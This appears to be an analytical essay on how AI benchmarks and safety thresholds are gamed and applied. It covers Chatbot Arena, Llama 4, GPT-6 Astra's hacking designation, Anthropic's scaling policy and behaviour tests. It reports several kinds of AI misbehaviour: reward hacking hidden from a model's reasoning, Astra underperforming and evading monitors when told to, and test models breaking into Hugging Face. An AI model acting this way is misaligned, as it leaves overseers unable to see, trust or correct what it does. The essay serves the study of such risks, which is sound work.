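Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. From these votes, the site estimates a strength *θ* for each model, such that

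P(*i* beats *j*) = *θᵢ* / (*θᵢ* + *θⱼ*),

and converts the strengths into scores on a logarithmic scale. A model with a lead of 50 points should win about 57% of its contests with the weaker model, and one with a lead of 100 points about 64%.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions of their models on the site under code names. A developer could release whichever version did best and never publish the other scores. Between January and March 2025, the team collected 5,864 contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It attributed 10 private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Some attributions may be wrong, since models don't always identify their makers correctly. Several members of the team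 worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

The advantage depends on how much the versions differ. If they are identical, their scores differ only by luck. With *n* votes, the standard error of a score is about 347/√*n*, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues multiply this by √(2 ln *N*) and estimate that the best score among 50 identical versions is overstated by about 18 points. Their formula gives too high a result when *N* is this small, and the exact value of *e*(50) gives 14. In a simulation of 20 versions that differed in quality, the best score was about 50 points higher than it would have been without private testing.

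The team also tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists on Cohere's internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more either way, so the gap between the identical copies is unsurprising, but it still gave them different ranks.

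Arena's operators dispute much of this in *Our response*. They calculate that testing 50 versions raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new users vote. They argue that the larger simulated gains depend on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. They also say that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, that they published this policy in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release. In their view, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. They did agree that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

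The two sides nearly agree about the part of the gain that comes from luck. An advantage of 11 to 18 points corresponds to a 52 or 53% chance of beating an equal opponent, instead of 50%. If the site pools new votes with old ones, this advantage shrinks slowly. For example, if a model received 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 afterwards, about three-fifths of an 11-point overstatement would remain, or nearly 7 points.

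Most of the larger gain is real. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example that Singh and colleagues use, and the standard error is 6.3, statistical error accounts for only about 9% of the winner's lead. Arena is therefore right that the chosen version wins more votes. But a developer whose versions average 1,200 could test 20 of them and enter one that scores about 1,239, ahead of a rival whose versions average 1,220 and who tests only one. The ranking would correctly show which entry voters prefer, but would mislead anyone who used it to compare how well the two companies build models. It also doesn't show whether voters' preferences are the right basis for choosing a model.

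### The Llama 4 that was ranked and the one Meta released

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a model of that name ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The programmer Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction saying that Meta's announcement credited the score of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download. The site's operators later said, in a statement Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, said they would add the released version, and updated their policies.

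The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). Models' scores often differed only slightly, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference between the two versions.

Meta said at the time that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

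Yann LeCun gave a different account as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview covered by The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds his recollection that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

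Reporting scores from different models on different benchmarks is more misleading than reporting one model whose scores were lucky. Suppose one version scores 85% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and another scores 70% and 80%. If a developer reports 85% and 80%, each score may be accurate, and retesting the same version would confirm it, but no customer can get both results from one model.

### Selecting on a test, training on similar tasks and training on the test

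According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A lab can turn a test into a target in several ways, and how it must check for damage to the test depends on which one it used.

| What the lab does | Effect on the model | Why the score can mislead | What can reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects candidates by their scores | None, since the weights stay the same | The winner was partly lucky | New tasks of the same kind |
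| Trains on tasks like those in the test | It gets better at that kind of task | The improvement may not extend to other work | A different kind of test |
| Trains on the test itself | It memorises answers | The score counts memory as ability | New tasks of the same kind |

Training on the test itself is direct contamination, and labs usually try to avoid it. Training on similar tasks is harder to judge, because models also learn to do a kind of task by practising it. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such training by fine-tuning three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent.

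| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with the site's human voters. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But that correlation comes from models that developers had already built, and it might be weaker among models trained specifically on such prompts.

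The MMLU result is also only weak evidence that the gain was useless, because practice in answering users' questions might make a model more helpful without teaching it more chemistry or law. To find out, a lab would need conversations with people who differ from the Arena's users, many of whom are developers. The Olmo 3 team had a held-out test of this sort in mathematics, and its model did much worse on it than a rival it had matched during development.

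A test that receives new questions every day is harder to train for, but developers can still do it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received through the Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025, so a developer that collects enough prompts one month will already have some of the next month's test questions.

### When training against a measure spoils it

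Choosing among ten candidates puts only mild pressure on a test, while reinforcement learning puts far more on its reward signals over many thousands of updates. If a model can earn a high rating without doing the work, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, training will tend to reinforce that shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that when there are several signals, training favours the one that is easiest to raise, and he thinks the user-feedback reward in GPT-4o was an example.

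Labs look for reward hacking partly by reading the reasoning a model produces before it answers. This reasoning may include an explicit plan to special-case the tests, which makes the shortcut easy to find. Penalising the model for such plans can remove them from its reasoning without stopping the reward hacking.

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

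| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A lab that tracked only the wording about shortcuts would have concluded that they had become much rarer, when they had probably become more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention became about four times as frequent. In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

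A lab can avoid this effect by never penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. But it then gives up a quick way to suppress reasoning it dislikes, and has to deal with the shortcuts directly, for example by fixing the tasks that reward them.

A model's reasoning may not reveal its shortcuts even when training doesn't specifically penalize mentioning them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from the word probabilities it had before reinforcement learning. This penalty doesn't single out talk of shortcuts. The models learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A lab therefore also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as hidden tests of the finished work.

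### Rules for using held-out tests

When luck may have raised the winning candidate's score, the simplest remedy is to test that candidate again on tasks that had no influence on the choice. Luck on the development tests doesn't carry over to the new tasks, so the second score is free of the selection error. However, the lab needs more tasks to do this. If it has only 500 and splits them in half, the standard error of each score rises from 1.8 points to 2.5, which makes both the choice and the check less precise.

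The check stops being independent if the lab runs all ten candidates on the fresh tasks and switches to whichever does best there. Running only two finalists is a reasonable compromise. If they are equally good and their results differ on 10% of 500 fresh tasks, the higher score will be only about 0.6 percentage points too high on average.

Some decline on the fresh test is normal, and the lab can estimate how much. It should also run the current model on both tests, since the new tasks may be harder, and compare the candidate's lead on each. With 500 tasks per test, 10% disagreement between models and ten equally good candidates, the lead should shrink by about 1.5 points, with a standard error of 2. If it shrinks by more than about 5.5 points, selection and chance alone are unlikely to explain the drop, and the lab should check for contamination or for training that matched the development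 tasks too closely.

A held-out test becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers change something in response to a score, they use the test a little more like a development test. If scores have independent errors of 1.8 points, choosing the better of two equally good candidates adds 1 point to the winning score, and choosing the best of 50 adds 4. The overstatement can grow faster if developers use each result to design the next candidate. A lab can limit this by deciding beforehand how many times developers may see results and recording each time they do. It can also show them less, such as only whether the candidate beat the current model by an agreed margin. With these limits, developers learn little about what to fix, and a good candidate that scored low by chance may not get a second test.

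Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for public leaderboards. A developer could test at most about three private versions at a time, would have to disclose how many it had tried, and could not withdraw a score. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, and a strict cap would give developers less feedback before release.

Private tests that the lab regularly replaces are harder to train for. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) recommends private, restricted or continually refreshed benchmarks to remedy contamination. MedHELM combines 14 private medical benchmarks, 7 that require permission and 14 public ones. But outsiders can't examine a private test for faulty tasks, and smaller labs may find it hard to get their models included. Replacing tasks is also expensive and interrupts comparisons over time.

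Running a private test can also reveal it to the developer, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt an outside tester sends. When Cohere went from one version on Chatbot Arena to three, the share of the site's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. An outside tester therefore needs either the developer's agreement not to keep or train on the prompts, or new tasks for the next round.

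Within a lab, one group can train the models while another writes the held-out test, runs it and returns only the result. This prevents developers from tuning a model to tasks they have seen, but it takes extra staff and slows repairs. The people who train a model are often best placed to recognise a false result, as when an Olmo 3 trial model scored zero in mathematics because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. Because they see only the result, the group holding the test has to read transcripts and look for such faults itself.

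Separating the developers from the people who hold the test also fails if the developers control which model is tested or which result counts. Chatbot Arena was independent of Meta, but Meta chose which version to enter and then released a different one. The two groups should agree beforehand which candidate will be used for the final test and what score it needs, and the test holders should check that the lab releases the same weights and settings they tested.

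## Applying release thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The candidate model that does best on a lab's tests may also be the first that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Labs set release thresholds to identify such a model before releasing it. But no test measures the danger directly, so a lab often has to act before it knows whether a model has reached the threshold.

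### From a feared harm to a test score

OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes who could use an AI model to cause what harm, and how. It then sets a threshold for each kind of harm that is meant to be measurable. It defines "High" capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as enough to open new ones.

Thresholds describe events in the world. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A lab can't safely test that by asking people to try, so it has to choose harmless tasks that need some of the same skills and decide what score would be worrying.

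These substitutes can be indirect. To check GPT-6 Astra for Critical capability in biology, OpenAI asked the model to predict the results of real laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

| What the model had to predict | Level of concern | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells of a kind used in gene therapy assemble (rank correlation) | 0.60 | 0.53 |
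| How mutations change the activity of a human protein (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear next as bacterial viruses and plasmids evolve together (prediction error, lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra scored below the level of concern on all four tests, but how much this rules out depends on how closely the tests match the danger. The coronavirus task covers existing viruses, while the feared harm involves designing new ones. OpenAI argues that a model that does badly on the protein task probably can't do open-ended design either, because open-ended design is less constrained and harder. The levels of concern are also rough. OpenAI based three of the four on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise both the tests and the levels.

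OpenAI retired two earlier tests after finding weaknesses in them. One gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that exactly one would bind, but some intermediate checkpoints inferred this from a variable name in the test environment. With that information, a model could have scored 20% by guessing, when the level of concern was 30%. The other test scored DNA designs using a second AI model's predictions, so a model could have scored well by exploiting errors in those predictions.

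The next step is to elicit the model's full ability. Safety training makes a model refuse many of the questions in a danger test, so labs also test a "helpful-only" version without the trained refusals. Refusals can lower a model's score substantially. On 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores were above the 36% level of concern, which OpenAI had based on the scores of 12 biologists with doctorates. But the helpful-only version isn't always stronger. On the human protein task, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version, and OpenAI used the higher figure.

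Labs sometimes fail to do even basic elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its policy's change log that some of its tests had not let the model reason before answering or take the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without its monitors detecting it. The monitors might therefore have missed it if Astra had held back in the biology tests, though this doesn't mean that it did.

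A lab also needs a margin, because a model just below a threshold may cross it after more training or with better tools. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It started requiring informal estimates of how much a model's performance would improve with further scaling and research instead. Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain fields.

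Comparing a model with its predecessor gives a rough idea of how far it is from the threshold. On the human protein task, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40, so two more increases of the same size would reach the level of concern. On the virus-shell task, the two models' scores were almost identical. Extrapolating from two scores gives a poor forecast, but it shows which tests the lab should repeat soonest.

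### Why "cannot rule out" became a trigger

After testing, a lab may conclude that a model has a dangerous capability, that it doesn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Inconclusive results have become common, and labs have had to decide how to handle them. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required anyone who wanted to release a model without further safeguards to make an affirmative case that it was far enough from each threshold.

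The rule uses the same reasoning as the decision to ship or hold a model, but the lab weighs the expected harm against the burden of safeguards, including the inconvenience to legitimate users, instead of the burden of holding the model. If the harm would be 50 times as great as the burden of safeguards that would prevent it, a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold is enough to justify them. A lab that waited until it was 90% sure would usually add safeguards far too late.

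An early case was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for weapons content. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of Anthropic's policy, writes in his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that the company activated the protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

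Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of the rewritten policy. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the models were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 99% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones would pass a set of quick tests. Failing lowers the chance of danger to 0.4%, but passing raises it only to about 14%. As models learn more biology, more of the harmless ones pass. If 95% of them do, passing leaves the chance of danger at about 10%.

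Longer studies could narrow the range, but their results tend to arrive too late. Anthropic supported a long trial of how much its models helped people with laboratory work, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

### GPT-6 Astra and Critical hacking ability

OpenAI applied the same rule to a higher threshold in 2026. Under its framework, a model has Critical hacking ability if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

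OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on the night of August 6, the company concluded it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all work by Astra agents and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading lab committed to slowing its own model over hacking concerns.

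ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, listed ExploitBench among the benchmarks that the model had saturated. However, a model gets full credit for one complete success in five attempts, so a perfect score doesn't mean that it succeeds every time.

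OpenAI also suspected contamination, because the flaws were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

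Twenty tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that solved 15 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. But the threshold depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws, and two confirmed discoveries are enough to show that it can find some. The new test couldn't show whether Astra could do this on many different systems, since all its tasks involved the same browser component.

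Experts therefore tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) outlines the results. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening a file in the browser was enough for one attack to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. The other took Astra from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

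An outside test supports the finding of a large increase in ability but not every part of the designation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports results on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

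The two assessments may differ because they used different targets, and there is no agreed measure of how "hardened" a target is. When Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine in Irregular's tests, the browser's sandbox was switched off, whereas OpenAI's experts saw Astra escape from a sandbox. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also predictions and are not always accurate, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. It is therefore hard to infer a limit on Astra's abilities from its failure on the Elite challenges.

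OpenAI's published evidence doesn't fully match its definition. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert assessment OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work without human intervention, which the September 1 announcement paraphrased more loosely as working without a person guiding each step. Someone reading the definition strictly could have left open whether the model was "Critical". The choice between "Critical" and "cannot rule out" mattered less than it would have under a rule that required proof, because OpenAI had already been acting on the possibility for more than three weeks.

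After the designation, the release depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework had offered little guidance on this when OpenAI revised it in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that it did not yet specify the responses to Critical capability. OpenAI identified two ways the model could lead to severe harm: attackers could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, added classifiers, and set up monitors that could stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Defenders were to get wider access later.

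On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker making ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why refusals need to be backed by classifiers, account checks and monitoring. OpenAI warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security.

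OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. OpenAI still considered the safeguards sufficient, partly because its tests of Astra's behaviour had gone well.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

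Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Rathod (2026), a blog post summarising the model's system card, reports that the model solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the first attempt. Like Astra's perfect score, this showed that the model's ability exceeded what the test could measure, but not by how much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

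Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers and gives defenders time to fix flaws before others can find them with a similar model. But it also withholds the benefits from everyone outside the programme and depends on Anthropic choosing the right organisations.

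On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because a user whose harmless question triggers the safeguards can still get an answer from the weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

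Both labs gave the public a restricted version and trusted defenders a more capable one, but only OpenAI acted under a written threshold for hacking. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking, and it did not require the company to hold back Mythos Preview. The case shows that a lab can act cautiously without a fixed rule, but the lack of one left outsiders with no published standard for judging whether Fable 5 was safe enough to release two months later.

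### When the tests run out

As models improve, labs run out of tests that can rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to check for High hacking ability because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic had the same problem with its AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

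When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff to decide that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. None of the 16 participants thought that better tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

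People who work with a model every day know things about it that short tests miss, such as whether it can recover from a mistake in a week-long project. But the 16 colleagues surveyed use the same tools and talk to each other, so they are likely to share blind spots, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than 16 independent judgements would be. They also worked for the company that would have had to meet further requirements if they had said yes. The survey asked whether the model could replace a person entirely, so everyone could correctly answer no even if the model could do most of a researcher's work and greatly speed up a team.

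Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, the policy would have required a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. Besides making these assessments, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for every clearly more capable model when it launched the previous one, Opus 4.5. As in May 2025, the company took a precaution without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

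This approach works well when the precaution is a report or a set of classifiers, but it is much harder to follow when the precaution is to stop developing new models. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth adding at a 2% chance of danger because the harm was 50 times their cost. If a long pause costs 25 times as much as the safeguards, the chance of danger has to reach 50% to justify it, unless the possible harm is also larger. A company that has promised to pause whenever it can't rule out danger therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that it has ruled danger out.

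### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's earlier policies, if a model reached a certain capability, the company had to have certain safeguards in place and would delay training or release until it did. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced much of this approach. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk low. The company now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also has to publish a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

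Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to other companies and governments, but its uncertainty weakened its public case. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

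Karnofsky puts more weight on how the old rules affected Anthropic internally. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force a unilateral pause and badly damage the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He thinks the company can be more honest in a Risk Report because no particular conclusion automatically stops development.

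He also argues that rules work best when they set ambitious but achievable targets. Many teams worked together to make Claude resistant to jailbreaks about weapons because of the ASL-3 requirements, and he believes this would not have happened without something like the policy. The requirements for higher levels had no such effect because nobody saw a realistic way to meet them in time. He also thinks the old policy may have led the company to focus its security work on preventing the theft of model weights rather than on less glamorous improvements.

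Critics reply that the rules were meant for exactly the situation in which following them became a burden. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that version 3 sets no condition that a model must meet before release. Version 3 recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He also criticises Anthropic for removing hacking from the areas covered and for setting no threshold between current models and the dramatic acceleration of AI research.

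Version 3 keeps some conditions. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if all of those competitors have strong ones. Mowshowitz points out that neither promise covers the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards.

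Another complaint concerns trust. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says that people made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky answers that voluntary pauses were never a main goal of such policies, that he expected major revisions from the start, and that he has seen few specifics about who relied on what. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But as Mowshowitz argues in an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an exception for emergencies is different from holding back only if everyone else does.

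In the comments on that post, one writer argues that Anthropic should have used its uncertainty to raise the alarm, by telling governments that its models might be dangerous and that no company could tell. Another says that the threshold criteria were vague from the beginning. A third replies by asking who at the time had predicted that labs would lose the ability to rule out danger long before they could demonstrate it, or had proposed better criteria, and nobody in the exchange could name any that would have worked.

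*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously supports Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. They write that their first reaction was rather negative, because the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They think it better to be honest about a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep.

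Williams and Freund also value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund think it could have made more firm commitments, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for more capable models. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

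The strongest argument for removing the rule is that a rule can distort the evidence that triggers it. Without the rule, there is less of that distortion, but also no assurance that evidence of danger will stop a release. Whether this is better depends on what Anthropic does when a Risk Report shows a high risk.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold was whether a model could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold is whether a model could replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need, and it covers weapons with effects comparable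 to COVID-19 or worse.

The threshold for automated research has changed the most.

| Policy version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. A higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation |

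In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The definition concerns the overall pace of progress, not AI's contribution to it. The second condition would therefore not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed so much that the overall pace stayed the same.

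Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady overall pace does not indicate. But the pace of progress can only be measured over time, and a lab has to decide about a model before it knows how that model will affect the pace. Version 3.4 therefore lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, so the decision again depends on the company's own forecast.

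## Acting on tests of model behaviour

Labs use behaviour tests to estimate what a model might do without anyone asking, whereas a threshold for hacking ability concerns what attackers could do with it. OpenAI had to judge Astra's unprompted behaviour as well as its hacking ability, because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing them. Behaviour test results now affect whether a lab continues training a model, lets its employees use it or releases it to the public.

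### What a behaviour test estimates

A single success can settle a capability test, because a model that exploits an unknown flaw once has the ability to do it. A behaviour test instead estimates how often a model does something it shouldn't, and that depends on the situation. If situation *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of a model's real tasks, and the model misbehaves in a share *rᵢ* of them, then

overall misbehaviour rate = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*.

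A test measures how often a model behaves a certain way in the situations its designers thought of, but not how often those situations occur in real use. If a model works around a warning in 19% of test runs and 2% of its real tasks contain such a warning, it will do so in about 0.4% of all its tasks. If only one real task in 1,000 contains one, the figure is about 0.02%. Neither estimate includes situations that nobody imagined.

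Testers often choose situations that are unusually likely to produce misbehaviour, to see enough failures to compare models. The failure rates are usually much higher than in normal use, so they are better evidence of how models compare than of how often a model will misbehave in practice.

If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs of a test situation, its true rate of misbehaviour in that situation could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of the 95% interval. After 500 clean runs, that upper limit is 0.6%, which would mean about 600 failures if the situation came up 100,000 times.

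### Pausing and restarting training

According to OpenAI, the models behind the Hugging Face break-in included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The company had weakened their refusals so it could measure their hacking ability.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning included some of Astra's training. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in alone, and also cited its findings about Astra's hacking ability.

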